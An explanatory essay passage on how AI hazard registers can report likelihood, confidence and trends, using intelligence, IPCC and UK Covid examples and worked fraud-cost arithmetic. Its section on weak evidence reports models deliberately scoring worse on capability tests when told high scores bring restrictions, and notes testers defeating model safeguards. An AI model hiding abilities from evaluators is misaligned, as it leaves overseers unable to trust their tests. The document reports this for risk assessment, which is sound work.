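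Agencies rated confidence in different ways. Most used the same three levels, and all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be trying to deceive them. The same evidence could therefore get "high" from one agency and "moderate" from another. The researchers also noticed that agencies seemed to choose "moderate" out of habit for most products.

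After senior readers complained, a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, issued guidance in 2013 that described confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgement, reflecting mainly how far the analysts trusted their sources. Conviction and trust in sources can easily differ, so this definition left room for more confusion. The 2015 revision of ICD 203 drew on the guidance, and agencies were still issuing new or rewritten instructions in December 2018.

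The paper also points out that the same factors influence both the probability and the confidence, a problem that better definitions wouldn't remove. The researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but with low confidence. They call this pairing nonsensical because such thin evidence couldn't justify near certainty. They considered better guidance, a rebuilt scale, a replacement and no change, and asked readers to choose.

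The IPCC's last step, combining two ratings into one confidence level, is nearly as loose as anything in ICD 203, but readers can see the two ratings and the written account and argue with them. Intelligence agencies often can't show their sources to everyone who reads their conclusions, but most AI hazard registers don't have that restriction.

### How far new evidence should move an estimate

A more exact way to think about confidence is to ask how far an estimate should move when new evidence arrives. Philosophers call an estimate resilient if it should move only a little.

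Beta distributions can describe the two companies' estimates. A Beta distribution is a curve over all the values that an unknown rate could have, and it is higher where a value is more plausible. Its shape depends on two numbers, which behave like counts of past cases in which the event did and did not happen. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the distribution's average, which serves as the estimate.

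The company that heard from ten firms, two of which had lost money, can write its belief as Beta(2, 8). The company with a hundred records, twenty of them frauds, has Beta(20, 80). Both then learn about the same five additional firms, three of which fell for a cloned voice, so each company adds 3 to its first number and 2 to its second.

| | Ten firms, Beta(2, 8) | A hundred firms, Beta(20, 80) |
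|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 2/10 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Range that holds the middle 90% of the curve | 4% to 43% | 14% to 27% |
| Estimate after 3 frauds in 5 more firms | 5/15 = 33% | 23/105 = 22% |
| Estimate after no frauds in 5 more firms | 2/15 = 13% | 20/105 = 19% |

The new estimate is an average of the old one and the newly observed rate, weighted by the number of cases behind each. For the first company that is (10 × 20% + 5 × 60%) ÷ 15, or 33%. For the second it is (100 × 20% + 5 × 60%) ÷ 105, or 22%.

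This helps a finance director decide whether to keep investigating. Suppose she would buy an expensive caller-verification system only if the chance of fraud were above 30%. If she has a hundred records, checking five more firms could not change her decision, since even five more frauds would raise the estimate only to 25/105, or 24%. If she has ten records, three frauds among the five firms would be enough. The extra enquiries are therefore worth paying for only if she starts with ten records.

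However, the counts have to come from real data. An assessor with no data could declare a belief of Beta(2,000, 8,000) and then ignore almost any new evidence. That would be stubbornness rather than confidence, which concerns how little the estimate *should* move.

The arithmetic also treats every firm as comparable. An estimate can be resilient to more evidence of the same kind but fragile to something new. A hundred records from before criminals could clone a voice during a live call may be of little use once they can. A register can record resilience in a short note on which finding would change the estimate, and by roughly how much.

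### Whether a single probability is enough

There is a good argument for leaving evidence ratings out of a register. On a common view of probability, an estimate already reflects everything the assessor knows and doesn't know. An assessor who doubts the data should adjust the estimate, perhaps towards the rate for similar events, and then report the result. On this view, "20%, low confidence" either counts the same doubt twice or shows that the assessor hasn't finished making the estimate. The Beta example seems to support this, because both companies should accept the same bets on whether the next firm will suffer a fraud.

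The argument holds for a single bet on a single event when nobody will learn more beforehand. But register keepers can usually investigate further, and many of their entries cover repeated events that share one unknown rate. Suppose an insurer covers ten similar firms and wants the chance that none of them suffers a fraud this year. If the true rate were known to be 20%, the answer would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Under Beta(20, 80) it is 12%, and under Beta(2, 8) it is 21%. The estimate for each firm is 20% in all three cases, but when evidence is thin the shared rate could easily be much lower or higher, so a year with no frauds and a year with many frauds are both more likely.

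Assessors who have counts like the insurer's should publish the whole curve, which is more informative than the word "low". But the curve depends on assumptions, for example that the firms are comparable and that all of them admitted their losses. Its width doesn't account for the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

Risk scientists attach a judgement of the "strength of knowledge" to a probability, usually rating it strong, moderate or weak. This judgement is part of the K in the Society for Risk Analysis's triplet. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tests of AI hiring tools. It separates lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce, from random variation, which it cannot.

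One of their examples shows that a margin of error isn't enough, because a precise result can rest on an unsupported assumption. Under a legal rule of thumb, a hiring tool treats a group unfairly if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. With enough applications, a researcher can measure this ratio very precisely. But there is no empirical evidence that 80% marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would, and more applications wouldn't provide it. Many evaluations omit even the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues found no estimate of variability for 75% of the results they reviewed.

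They also stress that strength of knowledge doesn't rate the assessors' competence. A careful team with little data will report weak knowledge, but its work may still be better than that of a team with plenty of data and undisclosed assumptions. Register keepers should explain this to their staff, who may otherwise choose "moderate" to avoid looking incompetent.

An assessor can also show weak knowledge in the estimate itself by giving a range, which Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing with familiar events. For example, a chance between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of getting one head in one toss. They report some consensus among risk researchers that a strength-of-knowledge judgement is a better addition to a probability than other statements of uncertainty, but say the best way to communicate risk is an open question.

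### Intervals, consensus and conviction

Registers often replace confidence with things that resemble it but are easier to obtain. The most tempting substitute is a narrow interval around a panel's average, like those in the MIT-led survey, which reflect only how much the average depends on who took part. The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experts, so quadrupling the panel halves it even if none of the experts has learned anything. Ten thousand people who had read the same two papers would produce a very narrow interval around a poorly supported number. For this sort of reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to confuse their confidence levels with statistical confidence.

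Consensus is a better sign, and the IPCC's procedure rates it alongside the evidence, but it can't replace evidence. Experts may agree because each has checked the finding, because they all trust the same source, or because they have talked one another into it. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Teams that update a register every quarter are especially prone to the second problem, because they have last quarter's rating in front of them when they meet. Hiding the old rating until everyone has written a new one is an easy precaution.

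The assessor's feeling of certainty is the weakest substitute for evidence. People can feel sure because a story is vivid or because they have told it many times, and many participants in the forecasting tournaments described earlier were more certain than their record justified. One check is to ask the assessor what would change the estimate. If the answer is "nothing", the rating reflects the assessor's temperament rather than the evidence. Another is to give a colleague the same file and see whether they choose the same level.

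### Weak points in the evidence about AI

Evidence about AI hazards has some recurring weaknesses, and each affects a confidence rating differently.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that these companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Five such tests by one company are a single line of evidence in the IPCC's sense. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or whose authors mostly work for one. Registers could easily mark their sources the same way.

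How much weight a result with an asterisk deserves also depends on its direction. In a trial run by Anthropic, people using its models without the usual safeguards did substantially better on tasks resembling the acquisition of a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. That finding led to extra work and restrictions for Anthropic, so it is more believable than a reassuring one would have been. But a reputation for powerful models has some commercial value, and an outside replication would still raise confidence.

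A good result on a safety test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test and hidden an ability, though a bad result is as strong as ever. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In an example with invented numbers, assessors think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. Now suppose that half of all models with the ability would recognise the test and hide it. The test then detects only 45% of them, and the chance after a pass is 0.165 ÷ (0.165 + 0.70), or about 19%. Assessors rarely know what share of models would hide an ability, so they can't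 tell whether to record 4% or 19% and should have low confidence in either figure.

Other flaws make a model look more capable than it is, as when it saw the test answers during training. In cyber security, Bengio and colleagues report errors in both directions. Benchmarks leak into training data, and outside testers got more out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. An assessor who knows only that tests are unreliable should lower the confidence rating, but one who knows which way a test errs can also correct the estimate.

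Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the systems in a year-old study could complete tasks only about a third to an eighth as long as those today's systems can complete. Bengio and colleagues included evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 every study in their report was at least a year old.

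In the Beta example, if assessors decide that an old record now counts for a tenth as much as a new one, Beta(20, 80) becomes Beta(2, 8). The estimate is still 20%, but confidence in it is much lower. Evidence about people and materials stays relevant longer than evidence about models. Studies of pilots who trusted a faulty automatic system are still informative about how office workers treat a chatbot, and the difficulty of obtaining a controlled pathogen doesn't change with each model release. A register should therefore date each confidence rating and set an early expiry for any that depends on tests of particular models.

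There are few or no real events to study for the most severe harms. Laws, treaties and the danger of publishing something useful to an attacker restrict research on biological weapons, so researchers often measure harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tests can produce plenty of data, but it is only indirect evidence about biological weapons. Even where events are common, their cause may be unclear. Counts of some kinds of cyberattack have risen, but Bengio and colleagues note that better detection could explain part of the rise.

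The ratings below apply the IPCC's procedure to some findings from the two international reports. They are one reasonable reading of the evidence the reports cite, and a specialist might change some of them.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI tools in real cyberattacks | Medium: reports from several companies, many of which sell AI or security | High | High |
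| People accept wrong AI suggestions too readily | Robust: an experiment with 2,784 participants, studies in medicine, older work on automation | High | High |
| AI has reduced jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | Medium: a relative fall of about 15% in US data, almost no effect on employment in Danish data | Low | Low |
| Current AI models help novices to make biological weapons | Limited: a few trials on substitute tasks, some already out of date | Low | No level, only the two ratings |

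Small changes to a finding can change its rating. The rating in the first row would drop to limited evidence if the finding were that AI had *increased* the number of cyberattacks. The third rating might improve if the finding were limited to one country, because the panel takes the gap between the American and Danish data as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Agreement is sometimes low because a finding combines two populations, in which case a more precise definition will help more than another study.

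Waiting for a better evidence rating before acting can be harmful. United Nations (2026), announcing the panel's report, warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to use it. Anthropic acted on weaker evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards. Its tests hadn't definitively shown that the model had crossed a danger threshold, but it couldn't rule out that further tests would. Readers can make sense of that decision only if they can see that the evidence was weak and the possible harm severe.

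### How two international reports word their evidence

Neither international report has ratings that are easy to copy into a register. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as "uneven". They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for security weaknesses in software, but for risks that depend on future abilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This broad division is useful, and their sections on individual risks discuss what researchers still don't know.

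Those sections, though, describe the strength of evidence with ordinary adjectives such as "limited", "mixed", "early-stage" and "speculative", which their introduction doesn't define or rank. A reader can't tell whether mixed evidence is better or worse than limited evidence. The word "mixed" also covers two different situations. For help with biological weapons, earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and they tested models that have since been superseded. For AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships, some studies link heavy use to loneliness, others find that chatbots reduce it, and others find no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. The IPCC's two ratings would separate the first case, which is mainly a shortage of good evidence, from the second, which is mainly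 a conflict between findings.

The 40-member United Nations panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027. Its preliminary report lists areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on whole economies, jobs and the environment, the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, and the effectiveness of laws and rules. This list amounts to a statement of low confidence about each area, and it is the most directly useful passage for someone keeping a register. The wording of the report's other claims varies. The executive summary states that AI assistance "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific papers by about 60% in some settings. A later section states that it "can cut" the work by about 60%, citing a single article from a dentistry journal. A reader who saw only the later wording would think the finding was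 better established.

The panel presents its text as a broad consensus and says it doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this obscures disagreements the panel's mandate requires it to document. They want the panel to set out competing positions where members differ, publish its method for reaching conclusions, and use calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty, so that readers can see how strong the evidence for each position is. They also point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

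The critics' objection to the panel's wording is fair. They find no sign that anyone has captured the panel, and their concern is what readers can check. Calibrated language would help only if the panel also rated the evidence behind its claims, which takes time to learn. Even in the IPCC's fourth round of reports, the three working groups favoured different terms, and one used only the ratings of evidence and agreement. The panel could realistically start with those two ratings in its first full report and add levels of confidence later.

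Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least three other people contributed to both. Citing them as independent assessments partly counts the same judgement twice.

Until such reports use defined terms, a register's keepers can quote the original wording with its date, look up the studies behind it, and add their own ratings of evidence and agreement. They shouldn't translate "mixed" directly into "medium confidence". For the trials on biological weapons, that would present a few small, ageing studies as a moderately well-supported finding.

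## Reporting likelihood and confidence together

Even when an entry has both a likelihood and a rating of its evidence, readers can mistake one for the other, as professional assessors have done in documents written for presidents. In everyday English, "I'm confident there will be a fraud" means there probably will be one. Someone who reads "voice-cloning fraud: high confidence" in a register may therefore expect a fraud, when the assessors meant they had good evidence for a 2% chance.

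### Confidence used as a probability

In 2007 the US intelligence agencies released the key judgements of an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The estimate defined high confidence as based on high-quality information and low confidence as based on fragments that couldn't support a solid inference. In the first key judgement, the agencies stated "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003.

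Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 uses of "confidence" in the key judgements, all conveying how likely a statement was to be true. They found no judgement with both a probability and a level of confidence. One judgement, made with "moderate confidence", was that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. A reader can't tell from this whether the chance that Iran was pursuing a weapon was nearer 20% or 60%, or whether "moderate" described that chance or the sources.

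The agencies mostly used "confidence" for past events and words like "probably" for future ones. People who don't know whether something happened can still give odds on it, though the agencies' habit is understandable, because a 70% chance that Iran had halted its programme sounds odd when it either had or hadn't. AI registers will contain many entries about past events, such as whether somebody has already stolen a copy of a company's model, and each needs a probability as much as any forecast does.

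Friedman and Zeckhauser trace the confusion between likelihood and confidence to analysts who see their job as finding the one right answer. These analysts assume that more good evidence always brings more certainty, so the two scales seem to them to measure the same thing. But anyone who knows what is in a shuffled pack of cards can have high confidence that the chance of drawing a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13, while remaining quite unsure of the next card.

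Political judgements can differ in the same way. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that in spring 2012 analysts could have been confident that Syria's president had a low chance of both keeping power that year and regaining his international standing. They would have been less confident in any estimate of his chance of falling, and less confident still in the odds of a particular successor. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give all of these estimates, each with its own confidence rating.

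### The American rule and the IPCC's rule

ICD 203, the American standard, addresses the problem with a rule that analysts "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. NIU (2024), the National Intelligence University paper, traces the rule to the 2013 guidance. The rule first applied to the president's daily briefing and the products of the National Intelligence Council, and ODNI extended it to all the agencies in 2015.

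The paper's example of good practice is a forecast that one invented country "probably will invade" another tomorrow, followed by a sentence that states moderate confidence and begins to explain why. The separate sentence is useful because it leaves room for reasons, which a bracketed "(moderate confidence)" doesn't.

However, the rule applies only to sentences that contain both a likelihood and a confidence level. The judgement that Iran had halted its programme contained only a confidence level, so an analyst could write the same sentence today without breaking the rule. A register can close this gap by always printing a likelihood, or the words "no estimate", beside each confidence level.

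The IPCC's approach is to restrict when scientists may give a likelihood at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out what authors should report, depending on how much they know:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Too little to measure the quantity, or to understand what drives it | Ratings of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| The direction of a change but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
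| The size to the nearest factor of ten | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| A range of values | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, in which their confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, in which their confidence should be high or very high |

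In the last two cases the authors don't have to state their confidence. A bare "likely" in an IPCC report should therefore mean that the probability is at least 66% and that the authors have high confidence in that figure. Few readers will know that the word also implies high confidence.

The two rules lead to different entries. For the company that based its 20% on ten firms, an American analyst would write the 20% in one sentence and "low confidence" in the next. An IPCC author would normally leave out the 20%.

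IPCC authors don't always follow the rule. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, quote a sentence that calls it "very unlikely" that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 will be more than 1.5°C above its 1850–1900 level, and adds "(medium confidence)". American analysts couldn't put those two phrases in one sentence, and the IPCC's rule, read strictly, wouldn't allow a likelihood there.

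The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment so that the reports would be consistent with those of the fifth. The guidance was still in use early in the seventh. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in February, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements, although the organising committee wrote the briefing and the IPCC has not endorsed it. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen assessments, including assessments of uncertainty. The IPCC (2026) announced that the results would guide authors working on the next reports.

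The IPCC still has time to revise its 2010 guidance note on uncertainty. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had funded another year of work without settling when the main reports will appear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues including Michael Mastrandrea, the note's lead author, argues that confidence statements often come from expert judgement when they should come from a process that others could repeat. For studies of whether climate policies worked, it proposes taking the evidence ratings from systematic reviews. Because the guidance could change, a register that borrows the IPCC's scales should name the 2010 version.

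### How IPCC authors use the scales

The IPCC's 2019 report on oceans and ice states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk since 1979 in every month of the year. Here "very likely" may be the result of a statistical analysis, which an author could still doubt because the analysis rests on assumptions. Or it may be the authors' overall judgment, in which case "very high confidence" would mean much the same thing.

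In interviews, twelve authors of that report and a companion report on land, and two IPCC officials who trained and supported authors, explained how they chose between the scales. Most used likelihood for the output of a model and confidence for their own judgement of the finding. One author thought "very likely" and "very confident" expressed similar levels of trust. The interviewees disagreed about whether "likely" on its own already implied high confidence, and most found the distinction between the scales confusing.

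Other problems came from how the authors worked. One team had usable figures for the future of glaciers but thought the underlying models were too simple, so it dropped the likelihood and wrote "medium confidence". It did this inconsistently because nobody was sure it was the rule. Some teams added the uncertainty terms after writing the text, which many interviewees blamed on lack of time. Only two of the fourteen interviewees had worked on the IPCC's physical-science reports, which use likelihood terms the most, so the interviews may overstate the confusion in those reports.

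Kause and colleagues measured the confusion in a 2018 online survey of scientists working on the IPCC's sixth assessment. About 200 of those invited gave percentage ranges for two likelihood terms, each paired with two levels of confidence. A range counted as correct only if it lay entirely within the IPCC's official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Scientists' ranges that lay inside it |
|---|---|---|
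| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test was strict, since a scientist who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% would fail it, but it was equally strict for all four phrases. The official range is the same at every confidence level. The scientists gave wider ranges, with ends closer to 50%, when they saw "medium" instead of "high", so they were letting the confidence level change the probability.

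The scientists also gave confidence levels where the guidance tells them not to. When both the evidence and the agreement were low, only 12% declined to give a level. One commented that the two ratings should stay separate because nobody could combine them in a single statement. These scientists had been chosen to write the reports, and readers of a hazard register will usually know less about the scales than they did.

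### Two columns in the UK's Covid assessments

Britain's health agencies used a simpler layout during the Covid-19 pandemic. For each new variant they published a one-page table, with columns for the colour grade given to each property of the variant, the confidence in that grade, and the reasons. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) defined the grades and the confidence levels. For spread between people, the most serious grade meant that the variant appeared to spread more easily than the original virus. Low confidence meant little or poor evidence, disagreement among experts, or no experience of similar incidents.

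The UK Health Security Agency's first table for Omicron, *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021), is dated 3 December 2021. The agency's assessment of 9 February 2022, which has the same title, covered BA.2, a later form of Omicron. The agency updated it two weeks later.

| Property | Omicron, 3 December 2021 | BA.2, 9 February 2022 | BA.2, 23 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall growth advantage | not listed | red, moderate confidence | red, high confidence |
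| Transmissibility | amber, low | red, low | red, moderate |
| Escape from immunity | red, low | amber, moderate | amber, moderate |
| Severity of infection | insufficient data | insufficient data | amber, moderate |

BA.2's existing colours stayed the same in those two weeks and severity received its first, but the evidence behind the ratings changed. BA.2 had become the dominant variant in England, its advantage had appeared in several countries, and people who caught it were infecting a larger share of their contacts than people with the earlier form. An official who had already acted on the first red could see that the second table supported the decision and gave no new cause for alarm. With only one rating, the agency would have had to either leave it unchanged, which would have hidden the new evidence, or raise it, which would have suggested that the virus had become more dangerous.

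The Omicron column also shows how an agency can publish a warning early without overstating it. The agency rated the threat to immunity red when it had no laboratory tests on blood from vaccinated people and no data on how well vaccines were working. It based the red rating on the virus's mutations, experience with earlier variants and an early analysis from South Africa. It had no comparable evidence on severity, so it gave no colour.

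An AI register can copy the layout, but its first column should hold the likelihood of a defined event. The colours for variants showed how each one compared with a baseline, not a probability, and the baseline changed. On the scale for Omicron, amber meant that it spread at least as easily as the variants then in circulation, while on the scale for BA.2, amber meant that it matched the first form of Omicron. BA.2's red therefore can't be compared with Omicron's amber.

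Even with two columns, the text beside them can blur the difference between likelihood and confidence. On 9 February the agency considered it "plausible", with low confidence, that transmissibility was contributing to BA.2's growth. On 23 February it considered this "likely", with moderate confidence. A reader can't tell whether the probability had risen, the evidence had improved, or both.

### Why multiplying likelihood by confidence is an error

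Discounting each likelihood in a register by its confidence, to get a single number to sort by, treats missing evidence as if it made the harm less probable. It also produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If a fraud has a 10% chance and low confidence halves that to 5%, the 90% chance of no fraud must also be halved, to 45%, because it rests on the same weak evidence. The two then add up to only 50%.

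Multiplying scores has the same effect. If red counted as 3, moderate confidence as 2 and high confidence as 3, BA.2's score for growth advantage would have risen from 6 to 9 in a fortnight with no change in the virus.

The discount can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of suffering a fraud that would cost it £100,000, and it can prevent the fraud completely for £8,000. The expected loss is £10,000, so prevention is worth buying. If the company halves the likelihood because the evidence is poor, it calculates an expected loss of only £5,000, declines the prevention, and is £2,000 worse off on average.

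Confidence matters when deciding whether to investigate before acting. The company's 10% chance of a fraud might be firm, as with a draw from a well-understood pack of cards. Or it might be the average of two equally likely cases, a 19% chance if criminals have a list of the company's staff and a 1% chance if they don't.

If the company could find out which case it was in, it would buy prevention in the 19% case, because £8,000 is less than an expected loss of £19,000. In the 1% case it would do nothing and accept an expected loss of £1,000. The two cases are equally probable, so its average cost would be (£8,000 + £1,000) ÷ 2, or £4,500. That is £3,500 less than buying prevention straight away.

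| Choice | Average cost if the 10% is firm | Average cost if it is 1% or 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Buy prevention now | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Find out first, then choose | £8,000 | £4,500 |
| Most that finding out is worth | £0 | £3,500 |

The two likelihoods are identical, and so is the best choice for a company that has to decide today. But one company should pay up to £3,500 for an investigation and the other should pay nothing. Decision theorists call this maximum the value of information. Readers can't work it out from a discounted likelihood, because they can't tell whether a 5% started as a firm 5% or a doubtful 10%.

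£3,500 is the most the investigation could be worth, since real investigations make mistakes and take time. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the chance of fraud would be 4.6% after a reassuring result and 15.4% after an alarming one. The company would buy prevention only after an alarming result, so its average cost would be £6,300 and the investigation would be worth £1,700.

Delay costs money as well. If a perfect investigation took three months and the company had no protection meanwhile, in the 19% case it would have roughly a 5% chance of suffering the £100,000 loss before it could act. The investigation would then be worth only about £1,000. For a fast-moving hazard, the company is often better off buying protection it can cancel and investigating while that protection is in place.

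As with the caller-verification system earlier, an investigation is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. An even mix of 9% and 11% wouldn't justify one, because both figures are above the 8% threshold at which prevention pays for itself. A register's keepers can record that threshold beside the likelihood, then sort entries by expected loss to decide what to prevent, and separately by value of information to decide what to study.

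### Whether to publish a probability that rests on weak evidence

Catastrophes are the hardest entries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. On this view, a register would be better without such estimates.

They consider three ways to arrive at such a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many similar houses, but human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from physics, but there is no equivalent theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check against a track record because no such event has happened.

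The figures already described give this argument considerable support. The specialists' estimate of 21.5% and the forecasting tournaments' estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% are too far apart to average sensibly, and the usual scoring method barely penalises mistakes about such small probabilities. The IPCC's rule also supports the argument, since it reserves statements of an event's likelihood for findings held with high confidence.

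The usual reply is that a decision-maker can't avoid acting on some probability. A company that declines to spend £8,000 to prevent a £100,000 loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 8%, whether or not anyone wrote a number down. In the American standard, ODNI takes the same side, telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to examine alternatives particularly when an improbable event could have a large effect.

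Supporters of this reply often overstate what it proves. Every choice does imply a threshold, but that doesn't make an assessor's guess a better guide than the decision-maker's own. The comparison with intelligence work is also imperfect, because an analyst who forecasts that a government will fall within a year soon finds out whether it did, while someone assessing an AI hazard may not.

A better reason to publish weak findings is that omitting them hides gaps in the evidence. In the IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019, statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but had almost vanished from the summaries that governments read. One author explained that governments could reasonably ask why the summary included things the authors had little confidence in. But someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether scientists found a danger improbable or lacked the evidence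 to judge it. That may be acceptable for most climate findings, since it keeps the document short. A hazard register exists partly to show where the dangerous gaps are, so leaving out weak findings would defeat much of its purpose.

Publishing the break-even probability avoids part of the dispute, because calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. It is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it would prevent. A measure that costs a hundred-thousandth of the loss is worth buying at any probability above 0.001%, which is below even the lowest tournament estimate, so the sceptical forecasters and the worried specialists should both want it. A measure that costs 5% of the loss is worth buying if the probability is 21.5% but not if it is 0.35%, and no evidence now available shows which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for measures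 this expensive.

The calculation assumes that the measure removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of it, the break-even figure for the cheap measure would rise to 0.01%, equal to the lowest estimate. Putting a value on the loss of a million lives is also a judgement, though people can at least debate it openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a single headline figure is strong because people will quote "21.5%" without its confidence rating, even if the register clearly prints the two together. Their case is weaker against a wide range that has named sources and is printed beside the break-even probabilities of the measures under discussion, because the width of the range shows how little anyone knows.

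### Wider ranges at higher confidence

In 2018 the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill suggested attaching each confidence level to a range of probabilities instead of to a finding as a whole. As Kause and colleagues summarise the idea, a wider range is more likely to include the true value, so assessors can have more confidence in it. The same evidence can then support several statements, such as medium confidence in a narrow range and high confidence in a wider one.

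The two companies with a 20% estimate show how this could work. Each company's belief curve gives a narrow range, which contains the middle 50% of the probability, and a wider one, which contains the middle 90%. For illustration, the narrow range can represent medium confidence and the wider one high confidence.

| Confidence | Range from ten firms | Range from a hundred firms |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11% to 27% | 17% to 23% |
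| High | 4% to 43% | 14% to 27% |

The weaker evidence now produces wider ranges, so the reader doesn't have to guess how "low confidence" affects a 20% estimate. The ranges can also inform a decision. The finance director would buy the caller-verification system only if the chance of fraud were above 30%. With a hundred records, both ranges lie below 30%, so she can decline it. With ten records, the medium-confidence range lies below 30%, but the high-confidence range extends well above it. She might accept medium confidence and decline if a fraud would merely be annoying, but if it would bankrupt the company, she has good reason to use the high-confidence range and either investigate further or buy the system as a precaution.

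The proposal also suits the IPCC's scale, whose ranges are nested. A team with only medium confidence that a probability is above 90% may have high confidence that it is above 66%. Under the existing rule, the team could write "likely" but not "very likely (medium confidence)".

The approach has drawbacks. An assessor can always reach high confidence by widening the range, at the extreme to an uninformative 0% to 100%. Giving two ranges per entry discourages this, because the narrower one commits the assessor to a more specific estimate. The curves in the example also assume that the firms are comparable. Assessors who doubt this would have to widen both ranges by judgement or lower the confidence level.

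Readers may also misunderstand the ranges. The scientists in the 2018 survey gave wider ranges when they saw "medium confidence", while under this proposal high confidence goes with the wider range. The two patterns don't contradict each other, since the scientists were interpreting a fixed phrase and the proposal starts from fixed evidence. But a reader used to the first pattern could easily take "4% to 43%, high confidence" for a mistake. A register can prevent that by writing "We have high confidence that the chance is between 4% and 43%." American analysts would have to split that sentence in two, because ODNI's rule has no exception for sentences where the confidence clearly refers to the range.

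## Reporting a trend

To report a trend, assessors need data that measure the same thing on two dates. Many registers reduce the result to an arrow. A finance director learns little from an upward arrow beside "voice-cloning fraud", because assessors use that arrow for very different developments.

### What an upward arrow can mean

| Development | Example for the voice-cloning entry | Has the danger to the company grown? |
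|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Cloned voices fool more listeners in tests | Only if criminals use the better models |
| More use | More criminals clone voices | Yes, unless defences improve as fast |
| Weaker safeguards | A popular cloning service stops checking for the speaker's consent | Yes, if that check was stopping people |
| More harm | Similar companies lose more money to the fraud | Probably |
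| More reporting | Banks start asking victims whether the caller's voice was fake | Not necessarily |
| A revised estimate | Assessors find old records showing that the fraud was always more common than they thought | No |

A revised estimate can still justify new spending, because the company needs better defences against a fraud that was always common. But the director needn't look for a recent cause or expect next year to be worse.

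Several of these developments can happen at once and in opposite directions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes rapid gains in ability. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about half by 2025. Meanwhile, some safeguards were improving. AISI's expert testers needed about ten minutes to get past one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. That comparison involves only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried and saw much less progress outside biology.

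Assessors can't infer the trend in safeguards from the trend in ability. When AISI plotted models' general ability against their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort developers put into defences seemed to matter far more.

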